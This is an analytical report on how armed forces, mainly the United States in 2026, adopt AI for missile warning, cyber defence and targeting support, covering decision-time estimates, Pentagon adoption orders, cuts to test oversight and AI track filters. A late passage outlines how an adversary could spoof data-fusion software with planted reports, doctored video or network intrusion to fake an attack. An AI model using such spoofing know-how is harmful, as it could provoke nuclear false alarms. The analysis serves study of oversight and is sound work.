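# Military Adoption of AI and the Risk of Accidents in Early Warning, Cyber Defence and Battlefield Decisions

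## Three military uses of AI and the time they leave for decisions

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once took human perception or judgement, such as recognising an object in a satellite image or summarising intelligence reports. Although public debate mostly concerns weapons that choose their own targets, much of the software helps staff detect missile launches, keeps intruders out of computer networks, or advises commanders on targets and intelligence. Speed matters in all three uses because even a correct answer is worth little if it comes late. Whether AI gives the people in charge more or less time to think is disputed.

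### The tasks

In early warning, satellites, radars, computers and staff detect missile attacks and report them to leaders. If an infrared satellite picks up a bright flash over a region with missile bases, somebody must judge whether the flash is a rocket engine. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 manual of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The manual lists aurora and solar glare among the background noise that can resemble a launch. It divides the work into detection (is it a missile?), discrimination (does it threaten anyone who matters to the United States?) and notification of the command centres. According to the manual, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but never brought to zero. AI could take over part of the detection and discrimination.

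The warning then enters the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the American system and describe its standard as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and must never launch without one or by accident. Faster warning helps the forces carry out an order, but its effect on the risk of an unauthorised or accidental launch is harder to work out.

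Automated cyber defence is software that detects, blocks, isolates or patches without waiting for a person to approve each step. If an office computer on an air base started contacting hundreds of other machines at three in the morning, the software would cut it off at once. That would stop an intruder from getting any further, but the cause might instead be a badly configured backup, in which case the base would lose a machine that somebody may have needed that night.

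A decision support system sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. It might rank two hundred buildings as possible targets, or summarise the night's intelligence in one page for a commander. These systems differ from autonomous weapons because the person has the legal and practical power to refuse the advice.

Two different kinds of AI do these jobs. A narrow classifier takes one sort of input and returns a label with a score, such as "missile, 0.97". It can raise a false alarm or miss a real threat, and its operators can make one error rarer but the other more common by changing the score at which the alarm sounds. It is weakest on inputs unlike its training data. This is a problem for nuclear warning because, as Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, hardly any data from nuclear crises exist. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026),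 in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, observe that an accuracy figure from testing is a statistic over many cases, so an operator cannot use it to predict whether the system is right about the case on the screen.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from huge amounts of text and writes prose. Its typical errors are an invented fact, a dropped caveat, or an answer biased by the wording of the question. A faulty summary reads as smoothly as a sound one, and the model has no single alarm threshold to adjust. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, judged such models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote in September 2025, which probably weakens the complaint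 about brittleness more than the one about opacity.

### The decision window

The decision window is the time left to choose a response after everything else has taken its share:

decision window = time until impact − (detection + assessment + consultation + transmission of orders)

Consultation here means reaching and briefing the president and advisers. Transmission includes the time that crews need to fire.

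Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gave a timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles and the US response. A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust one minute after launch. By minute 4, the warning teams must say how confident they are that North America is under threat. Alerting and briefing the president takes until minute 10. The president deliberates until minute 17, and then the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends a launch order about half as long as a tweet. Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles, which leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

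The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), an American advocacy group, gives a flight time of as little as 10 to 15 minutes for a submarine-launched missile. The second column below subtracts the same times for Blair's steps from this flight time.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Time until impact | 27 | 10 to 15 |
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 |
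| Consultation | 6 | 6 |
| Transmission of orders and firing | 10 | 10 |
| Decision window | 7 | −10 to −5 |

A negative window means that even a president who decided instantly could not launch the whole silo force before the warheads arrived. Launching faster would not by itself create time to decide. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hair-Trigger Alert* puts the launch of land-based missiles within five minutes of the president's decision, but using that figure instead of Blair's ten still leaves a window of zero at best. At the extreme, Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that submarine missiles on flattened flight paths could arrive in about the time it takes to launch a land-based missile. They also found that such missiles would need manoeuvring warheads to hit hardened targets such as silos. The more immediate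 worry is that missiles from a submarine close to the coast could kill the president, who makes the launch decision.

Seven minutes is one estimate among several. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports in its primer on launch authority that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, estimates two or three at best. The estimates may differ partly because they assume different standards for confirming an attack. The United States follows a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires a missile warning to be confirmed by "two independent information sources using different physical principles", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). In practice, infrared satellites detect the missiles first and radar confirms the attack afterwards. On Blair's timeline,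 the radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. A president who waits for radar confirmation at minute 15 has two minutes left.

The rule works only if the two sources are independent. If both pass through the same computer, a single fault in it can make both fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

These calculations assume launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue that this picture is misleading. They write that the United States keeps the option, but its policy under several administrations has been not to rely on it. Submarines on patrol would survive to retaliate, so a president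 can always wait. They also reject the idea that decisions move in only one direction from alarm to launch. Advisers would go back and forth between working out what is happening and weighing responses, and in a regional war they might have hours or days.

That correction is fair, and in most imaginable crises the window is surely longer than seven minutes. But it could still be that short. The same study describes a warning system built so that a president could decide within minutes, and a frightened president might do so. The president also might not get good advice in the time available. The Arms Control Association has published an account of real emergency conferences, set off by other countries' missile activity, in which notification often failed to reach key advisers in time.

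Air defence leaves much less time. A missile that flies one kilometre a second and appears on radar sixty kilometres away leaves one minute for all the terms in the formula combined. Commanders in a war zone accept more errors in exchange for speed. Hayes quotes the American doctrine of "assured" warning, under which theatre warning staff put the quickest report ahead of the unambiguous one. In network defence, "impact" is the moment when an intruder reaches the next machine. A person at a keyboard may take minutes or hours to do that, while a self-spreading program may take a fraction of a second. People cannot approve each step at that speed, so they must make their decisions in advance, when they set the rules for the software.

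Target selection often has no physical deadline like a missile's arrival, but the people doing it can still be short of time. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time, as in missile warning, from scarcity that an organisation induces. Their example of induced scarcity is the Israeli army's reported use of AI-generated target lists in Gaza. An anonymous source told the magazines +972 and Local Call that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If the account is accurate, the pressure came from superiors who wanted people to approve targets as fast as the system generated them.

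### Kinds of failure

An accident is harm or a military act that nobody in authority intended. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile batteries with human operators in the loop shot down several friendly aircraft. A near miss is a failure that somebody catches before it causes harm. According to Blair, STRATCOM mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one during an exercise. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening, such as the Soviet satellite report of five American missiles in September 1983. A false alarm can also be a near miss, and it becomes an accident if leaders fire because of it.

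Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows through acts whose effect on the other side nobody intended or foresaw. Chambers and colleagues give the example of a nuclear strike that planners meant to be limited but that kills many civilians and provokes a heavier reply. They consider this kind of misjudgement during a war a greater risk than a massive launch in response to a false alarm. A deliberate attack, such as Japan's on Pearl Harbor in 1941, is one that leaders intend, so better software might prevent many accidents without making such attacks less likely.

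Two biases affect how people use machine advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output even when it is better than one's own judgement. Either can make a good system ineffective, and training people against one may well encourage the other.

In a tightly coupled system, the parts act on one another so fast that people have little time to intervene. Hayes's account shows how a force can tighten the coupling on purpose. In peacetime, operators who send out theatre missile warnings must take two actions to release a message, such as pressing the button twice, so that nobody sends one by mistake. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one action. This removes the safeguard when a mistaken message would do the most damage, because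 a late message would also do the most damage then.

### Where the saved minutes go

Messmer, writing for the London institute Chatham House, makes the hopeful claim that early warning systems using AI could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, because AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) found several Chinese analysts who expect the same and also expect AI to better distinguish real alarms from false ones.

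Blair's timeline limits how much time AI could save after a launch. Perfect, instantaneous software would remove the three minutes of assessment, extending a seven-minute window to ten. It could not bring the radar confirmation forward, because the missile must first climb into the radar's view. A clear display might also save some of the six minutes of consultation by replacing part of a spoken briefing. Detecting preparations before a launch may save much more time. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of the signs that an adversary is about to act, and nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to spot launch preparations. An hour's notice is worth far more than three minutes, although a convoy leaving its garage is a far more ambiguous sign than a rocket plume.

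Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the minutes saved by the software would reach the president. They argue that the stakes are so high that somebody must verify what the software reports, and that its opacity makes verification slow. If the software saves three minutes and checking takes four, the president's window shrinks from seven minutes to six. But they give no measurements of how long such checks take, and human analysts' assessments need checking too. Their argument is a good reason to measure the whole process, from flash to decision, before promising a president more time.

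If the software does save time overall, commanders still have to choose how to use that time. They can keep the launch deadline where it is and give the leader three more minutes, or they can build a quicker military posture around the faster warning. Richter and Tom see signs of the second choice in China, whose forces prize reaction speed, and cite official praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. They also worry about software that combines all the sensor data into one assessment, since operators may then be unable to trace an alarm to two separate sensors. Their evidence is mostly published Chinese research, and they admit that the actual rules for nuclear use are hard to know from outside.

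A country's nuclear posture can shorten the time for a decision even when every machine works. A leader with no early warning has to wait for the explosions, and then has hours or days to respond. With satellites, fast software and missiles that are ready to fire, the same leader can respond before the explosions, but has only minutes to decide. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. This could mean that the president understands the situation sooner and has longer to think, or just that the order goes out earlier.

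The risk of accidents depends a good deal on adoption pace, which is how quickly a force moves a technology from availability to routine use, including the time it spends on training and on test and evaluation. Test and evaluation are the trials, held before and after a force fields a system, that establish whether it works and how it fails. Operators who have watched a system fail in trials have some idea of when to doubt it. A force that skips those trials can use a faster warning system sooner, but its operators will discover the failures on duty.

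## How fast armed forces are adopting AI

The best public evidence of how fast armed forces are adopting AI comes from the United States. In 2026, its leaders told the armed forces in writing to start using new AI models within weeks of release. By then, the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work had lost about half its civilian posts.

### The January 2026 strategy

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become "AI-first". The memorandum is titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026).

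Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which coordinates the department's AI work, to arrange with AI companies for the armed forces to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. A company's ability to keep to that schedule is now "a primary procurement criterion". The 30 days have to cover security checks, connection to military networks, trials and training. Companies could allow more time for this by giving military testers a model before its release, but Hegseth did not ask for that.

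The work also starts again with every new model release. Suppose intelligence analysts have learned over several months that one model tends to drop caveats from its summaries. Its replacement may keep the caveats but get dates wrong, and the analysts have to discover that for themselves.

Hegseth set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that the department made itself rather than laws that Congress passed. His list of "blockers" includes contracting and hiring, as well as test and evaluation and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. On a plain reading, the board can excuse a project from any trial that no statute requires. The public text sets no conditions for a waiver and does not require the board to publish its waivers.

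Hegseth also required officials to measure speed. He named seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, which develops AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). The CDAO reports each project's "deployment velocity" and cycle time to the deputy secretary every month, and ranks a larger group of projects by speed and impact. Later funding will depend mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". A project leader who spends two extra months on trials risks a lower ranking. Measuring mission impact might expose a tool that plainly does not work, but Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors or near misses.

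The strategy's most quoted line is probably Hegseth's claim that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for the match between what a system does and what its designers intend, and in that sense he was telling the armed forces to field models that will sometimes do things nobody wanted. Officials also use it for agreement between offices. Either way, he ranked delay as the greater danger without estimating either risk.

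He also wanted contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", so that vendors could not restrict military applications. Companies impose some of those restrictions for ethical reasons or because they worry about publicity, but they may impose others because they know the model is not good enough for the job. A force that removes a restriction of that kind still needs another way to learn what the model cannot do reliably.

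### Memorandum 11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

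Unlike Hegseth's strategy, Memorandum 11 has a pillar on assurance. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously. A robust system is defined as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", so a missile-warning classifier would have to cope with a crisis unlike anything in its training data. But Trump set no thresholds, so agencies decide how much testing is enough.

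As part of the assurance pillar, agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can switch off a system that troops depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a force from losing its software during a war, but it doesn't address the risk that software works as delivered and still gives wrong results.

Trump gave officials 90 days for some tasks and 120 days for others:

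| Due in 2026 | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Revise Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex |
| 3 September | Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range |
| 3 October | Speed up the purchase of advanced models from several vendors |
| 3 October | Create a training curriculum |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for test and evaluation |
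| 3 October | Develop a joint strategy for managing AI risks |

Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these deadlines officials met. Two White House officials review the testing methods, and agencies will publish them only "where appropriate", so their absence in December 2026 would be weak evidence of a missed deadline. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised Directive 3000.09 or announced a delay, but it may have finished the revision without releasing it.

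In January, Hegseth asked for deployment within 30 days, but the standard testing methods were not due until October. The demand for speed therefore came before a common standard for judging whether a fast deployment had gone well. Individual programmes already had their own ways of testing, so they could still test in the meantime.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

The last public version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced one from 2012. Its guidelines aim to make failures in weapons with autonomous functions rarer and less harmful. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and some weapons need approval from a panel of senior officials.

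There is little public evidence that the directive has either slowed innovation or worked as a safeguard. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the deputy secretary had waived the review, which the directive allows "in cases of urgent military need". Later reporting did not clear this up. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through the process.

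The policy also covers little of the software in early warning, cyber defence and decision support. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern them and that the department saw no need to add them. A satellite that reports missile launches is not a weapon, and a program that ranks targets for a person to approve is not usually considered one either. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the official definition should change to treat the software-driven kill chain, including such programs, as a weapon system in its own right.

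Memorandum 11 requires the directive to be reviewed every year, for the first time. This could help the rules keep up with the technology, or give officials a yearly chance to loosen them. The revision has also become a focus of a wider argument in Washington. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes that argument as a dispute over whether the government has adequate safeguards for AI-assisted bombing.

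Congress may write some rules itself. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The framework emphasises human judgement and responsibility, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If these provisions become law, their statutory status will prevent the Barrier Removal Board from waiving them, which may matter more than their exact wording.

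### Fewer people to check the weapons

The distinction between statutory and non-statutory rules had already reshaped weapons testing. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth told it to drop every function that was redundant or that no statute required, and to cut its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures for authorised civilian posts give these totals:

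| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The office lost two thirds of its posts within weeks and had regained about a quarter of the lost posts by January. The recovery was strongest in two areas that matter for missile warning and network defence. Cyber assessment now has nearly as many posts as before, although the people who held the restored posts may not have returned.

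The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found several reasons for this, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. The remaining staff still had more to do, as the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the cuts to 5.8 straight after them. With 45 posts and the same 173 programmes, the figure would be 3.8. These ratios leave out military staff and count some administrators, so they are only a rough guide to workload.

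The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on extra programmes, or programmes in fields where they lacked expertise. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months because work on a support contract had stopped. The officers have an interest in defending their office, but they are also best placed to know which tests they no longer follow.

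The gap in test oversight is widest for the programmes meant to field equipment fastest. The Pentagon has a streamlined route for these, called the middle tier of acquisition. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the test office's oversight list in February 2026 included only 15 of roughly 110 active projects on this route, although the office had received $10.6 million two years earlier specifically to oversee more of them. The action officers worry that the services could use the route to avoid certain tests.

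All these figures cover weapons in general, and an AI project can have good testers of its own even if the central office is short of people. A second GAO report, from October 2026, dealt with AI directly. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises it. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 64 tasks for using AI responsibly, including work on testing and training. By April 2026 it had finished about 55% of them, leaving 29 incomplete. The targets were 56% for fiscal 2024 and 76% for fiscal 2025, so the department was still slightly short of a target due a year and a half earlier. Only three of the ten authorised posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division were filled, and a council that coordinated the work had not met for months.

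GAO noted that the CDAO counted completed tasks but had no measure of whether AI use had become more responsible, so completing all 64 would not show that it had. A signed policy counts as a completed task even if nobody follows it. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers findings in which officials acknowledged that some projects depart from the guidelines.

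### How many people use the tools

Many military and civilian staff already use AI through GenAI.mil, a platform that gives them access to commercial models, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put its users at 80,000 in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). This 1,775% increase is so large partly because the platform was new in December, but 1.5 million is about half of the total workforce of about three million. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Memorandum 11 cites "surging demand" as a reason to speed up adoption, and these numbers support that claim.

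Uptake is also uneven. About half the workforce had not used the platform by June. A count of users does not show whether an officer tried the platform once or relies on it every day, or whether they used it to fill in a travel form or to write an intelligence summary.

Michael's own example was loading documents into the system to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000 (Fortune, 2026). There is usually time to correct a mistake in such a report, so rapid adoption in the office is weak evidence of danger in a command post. But staff may carry habits from one to the other. An analyst who has accepted a hundred good drafts from a chatbot may check the next one less carefully, even if it concerns a possible missile launch.

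Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding and tracking targets, is closer than GenAI.mil to the decisions that could cause an accident, and American forces used it in the war with Iran. GenAI.mil's growth does not measure Maven's, because the two systems have different users and their errors have different consequences. Useful data on Maven would include how many targets operators approved, how many they rejected and how long they spent on each.

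Hegseth wanted the seven pace-setting projects to give their first demonstrations to users within six months, by 9 July 2026. The deadline shows what he intended, but not how many projects were ready or whether the software worked in the demonstrations.

Some of the caution about adoption comes from people who know the technology well. Shanahan, the retired general who called language models too brittle for intelligence that feeds nuclear decisions, was the first head of Project Maven and is hardly an opponent of military AI. His warning concerned one use in which mistakes would be catastrophic. A department-wide target, such as 30 days for every new model, does not distinguish that use from drafting reports.

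### Comparing countries

The United States and its allies describe human control in similar terms, which The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. What these standards require depends almost entirely on how commanders interpret "appropriate". A commander who spends 20 seconds on a target and one who spends an hour could both claim to meet the standard, so the wording cannot show which force is adopting AI faster.

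Memorandum 11 claims that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no evidence. The Chinese research that Richter and Tom examined contains evidence both for and against this, and it may be more or less advanced than what Chinese units actually use.

The best-known evidence of Israel's speed is an anonymous account of the army spending 20 seconds on each target. That account describes how the army used its target lists, but not how long anyone had tested the software that produced them. Russia and Ukraine have had strong wartime reasons both to hurry and to hide what they field, so published policy would be a poor guide to how fast either country is adopting AI.

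Even the American public record has important gaps. Hegseth's 30-day target is public, but officials would not disclose which weapons had passed the review for autonomy. Ranking countries by how fast they adopt AI would require comparable figures on how long each one tests a system before using it, and principles of responsible use do not include such figures. The United States may seem more hurried than other countries partly because it publishes its orders.

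### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "speed wins". He says commercial models become "smarter and more robust every day", so a force that uses models "months or years old" gives away its advantage. This is partly an argument about safety. If a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, every month of delay keeps the worse model in service. After two years of careful trials, a military could end up certifying a model that should already have been replaced.

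Trump added that AI can protect troops and make attacks precise enough to spare civilians. On that view, caution also leads to deaths, though they are harder to count than deaths from accidents. Falling behind can also be fatal. If an air defence crew has one minute to identify a missile, a thoroughly tested system that takes two minutes doesn't help them.

Proponents also blame the way the Pentagon buys things. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a planned Autonomous Warfare Command as an answer to an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, two months after Hegseth's proposal, the project's leaders issued an internal memorandum with near-term deadlines for setting up the command. That is fast for a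 bureaucracy of the Pentagon's size. Andrew Mapes, a senior official at the CDAO, made a similar case for reorganisation in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts had feared that moving the CDAO under the technology chief would sideline it, but Mapes said the move let it work "much more quickly". The office still has seven vacant positions in its Responsible AI Division, so the reorganisation has not helped every part of its work equally.

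The best argument for speed, in my reading of Hegseth's strategy, is about learning.

He wants to put software in operators' hands and gather their feedback "within days not years", because he expects quick failures to lead to quick improvement. This works well for common faults. With ordinary office software, wide release can find faults that a cautious trial would miss. Suppose a model makes a certain serious error once in 10,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing it, but if a million people each use the model once a day, the error will occur about 100 times a day and somebody will probably notice and report it.

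The argument is much weaker for missile warning. Real attacks almost never happen, so operators cannot learn from them day to day, and the first serious error may come in the crisis for which the force bought the system. Feedback also helps only if people can recognise the error. A user soon notices a wrong date in a travel form, but may never learn that a summary left out the one report that contradicted the rest.

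In December 2025 GAO compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. It concluded that more testing of this kind could speed up acquisition. If that is right, Hegseth was wrong to list test and evaluation among the blockers without separating useful trials from wasteful ones. Repeated testing also requires testers, and the Pentagon began its cuts with the people who oversee them.

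The American documents show that leaders want faster adoption, that staff have taken up at least one tool very quickly, and that fewer people now work on oversight, but not that accidents have become more common. Showing that would require records of how long similar systems were in trials and how often each then failed in service, including near misses. A 30-day order could lead to many accidents, or to few if the models are good, the uses are harmless, or commanders quietly take longer.

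## AI in missile warning today

As far as public documents show, the AI tool closest to service in American missile warning is a filter that discards false missile tracks. A more ambitious project, meant to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture, was still taking bids in September 2026. Both would operate before the president hears of a possible attack. American and Chinese leaders have promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but that promise does not cover this earlier stage.

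### What is in service

The US Space Force watches for launches with the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a set of satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. It recently retired the last two satellites of the 1970s-era Defense Support Program as it prepares to field a new warning network, according to Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*.

Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes a ground system called FORGE, which is meant to collect and combine data from old and new satellites and other sensors. A warning squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's new data processing on 23 September 2025. Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that runs the squadron, says the new processing is faster, more accurate and more resistant to cyberattack. Ordinary software could deliver all of these improvements, so FORGE isn't evidence of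 AI in the warning chain, although AI tools would probably have to connect to it.

The false-track filter is certainly AI. It grew out of an innovation contest at Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force. The winning team proposed using machine learning to tell missiles from everything else by comparing dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude. The defence company Northrop Grumman developed a version for SBIRS. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use was due to start in 2025. The trade publication C4ISRNET gave early 2025 as the delivery date.

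It is unclear whether operators now rely on the filter. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page lists it as a product, which shows only that the company offers it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) still said its benefits would follow "if successful".

The fusion project belongs to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a call for bids that closed on 24 September 2026, so nothing from it can have been in service for long, if at all. DIU does not say that the software is for nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) discusses it in the context of missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which incoming missiles to target with their scarce interceptors. A mistake there may waste a Patriot missile or let a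 warhead through. But the same picture of "space and missile threats" would be just as useful to the staff who warn the president, and they would probably be shown it too.

Other uses of AI are further from the sensors. Work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continues, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) covers a panel at which officers described what they wanted next, including AI that predicts when NC3 equipment needs maintenance.

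| Use of AI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filtering false missile tracks | Service planned for 2025, not confirmed |
| Cyber defence of NC3 | Work under way |
| Fusing satellite, radar and intelligence data | Bids closed in September 2026 |
| Decision support for STRATCOM's leaders | In development since at least 2024 |
| Choosing the route for a launch order | Idea that a general put forward in 2025 |
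| Predicting maintenance of NC3 equipment | Idea that a colonel put forward in 2025 |

### From the sensor to the president

**Detection.** A satellite first has to detect a flash. Agahi describes how AI could then compare the flash's infrared signature with those of known missiles. Training data for this step are not especially scarce, because countries test missiles every year and fire many more in wars. But the recordings cover missiles that have already been launched, and some come from satellites that the Space Force has since retired. A classifier could do worse on a new missile or on data from a new sensor, and its operators might not find out until an important launch.

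Some new weapons would make leaders depend for longer on software's interpretation of satellite data. Infrared satellites should see the rocket that boosts a manoeuvring glide weapon, but the glider then flies lower than an ordinary warhead, so radar detects it later. Until then, the president has only the satellite report and whatever software interpreted it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary, argues that these weapons reduce the time for a decision to single-digit minutes because they get much closer before sensors detect them. That is too strong if the sensors include infrared satellites.

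**Track filtering.** According to Space Systems Command, staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That is about one potential event every seven minutes, and roughly five real events a month. Operators examine and dismiss the false alarms, which do not reach a president. Removing 80% of the false alarms would leave about one potential event every half hour. Operators would then have far more time to examine each one and less reason to assume it is false.

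Northrop's headline figure of 80% covers only false tracks. A filter can also discard a real missile, and the rate of that error would be hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the filter discards fewer than one real missile in 1,000, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 real launches without it discarding any. At five launches a month, that would take 50 years. Testers can use old recordings, and a war like the one with Iran produces launches much faster, but most of those are shorter-range missiles. One remedy is to move doubtful tracks to the bottom of the operator's list instead of hiding them. Space Systems Command says it aims to reduce the false events "presented to operators", which sounds more like hiding them.

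**Fusion.** DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar, map data and classified intelligence reports. This could help separate objects that fly close together, which DIU says existing tools struggle to do. Results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams have about three minutes for their assessment, so cutting the delay from five seconds to two would make almost no difference to a president. It would matter for interceptors or other machines, and DIU does want a direct feed into automated command-and-control systems. It also wants alerts that can be used whether an analyst is in the loop, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automated.

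The software is supposed to uncover patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". It is not obvious how an analyst would check such a pattern in the time available. To help with this, DIU requires a confidence score, transparent reasoning, a record of where the data came from, and documents that let the government evaluate the models and their training data. However, it lists a demonstrated ability to validate performance on representative test cases only as a "differentiator", which helps a bid but is not required. Proof that the system stays stable at peak load is also only a differentiator, although a large attack would be one of the most likely causes of a peak. Normal traffic is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, and the peak is about five gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much.

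Fusion may also make the satellite and radar reports less independent of each other, which would weaken dual phenomenology.

Combining data from many sources also gives an adversary more places to spoof the system, which means feeding it false signals so that it reports something untrue. Faking a rocket plume in front of an infrared satellite is hard, but planting a false intelligence report, doctoring a video or breaking into the network that carries the data is probably easier, and software that combines these sources would be exposed to all three. AI Frontiers notes that making AI robust against manipulated inputs has historically been very difficult. A state planning an attack would normally want to hide its missiles, so a false attack is more useful to a third party that wants two nuclear powers to fight, or to somebody who wants to see how the other side's warning system reacts.

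**Fault diagnosis.** Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. This is among the most attractive uses, because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms and because equipment breaks often enough to supply training data. But mistakes could be dangerous. If the software misses a fault, operators may trust the resulting false alarm more than they would have without the software. If an attacker has jammed a radar, the readings may look much like an ordinary malfunction, and the software could mistake the attack for one.

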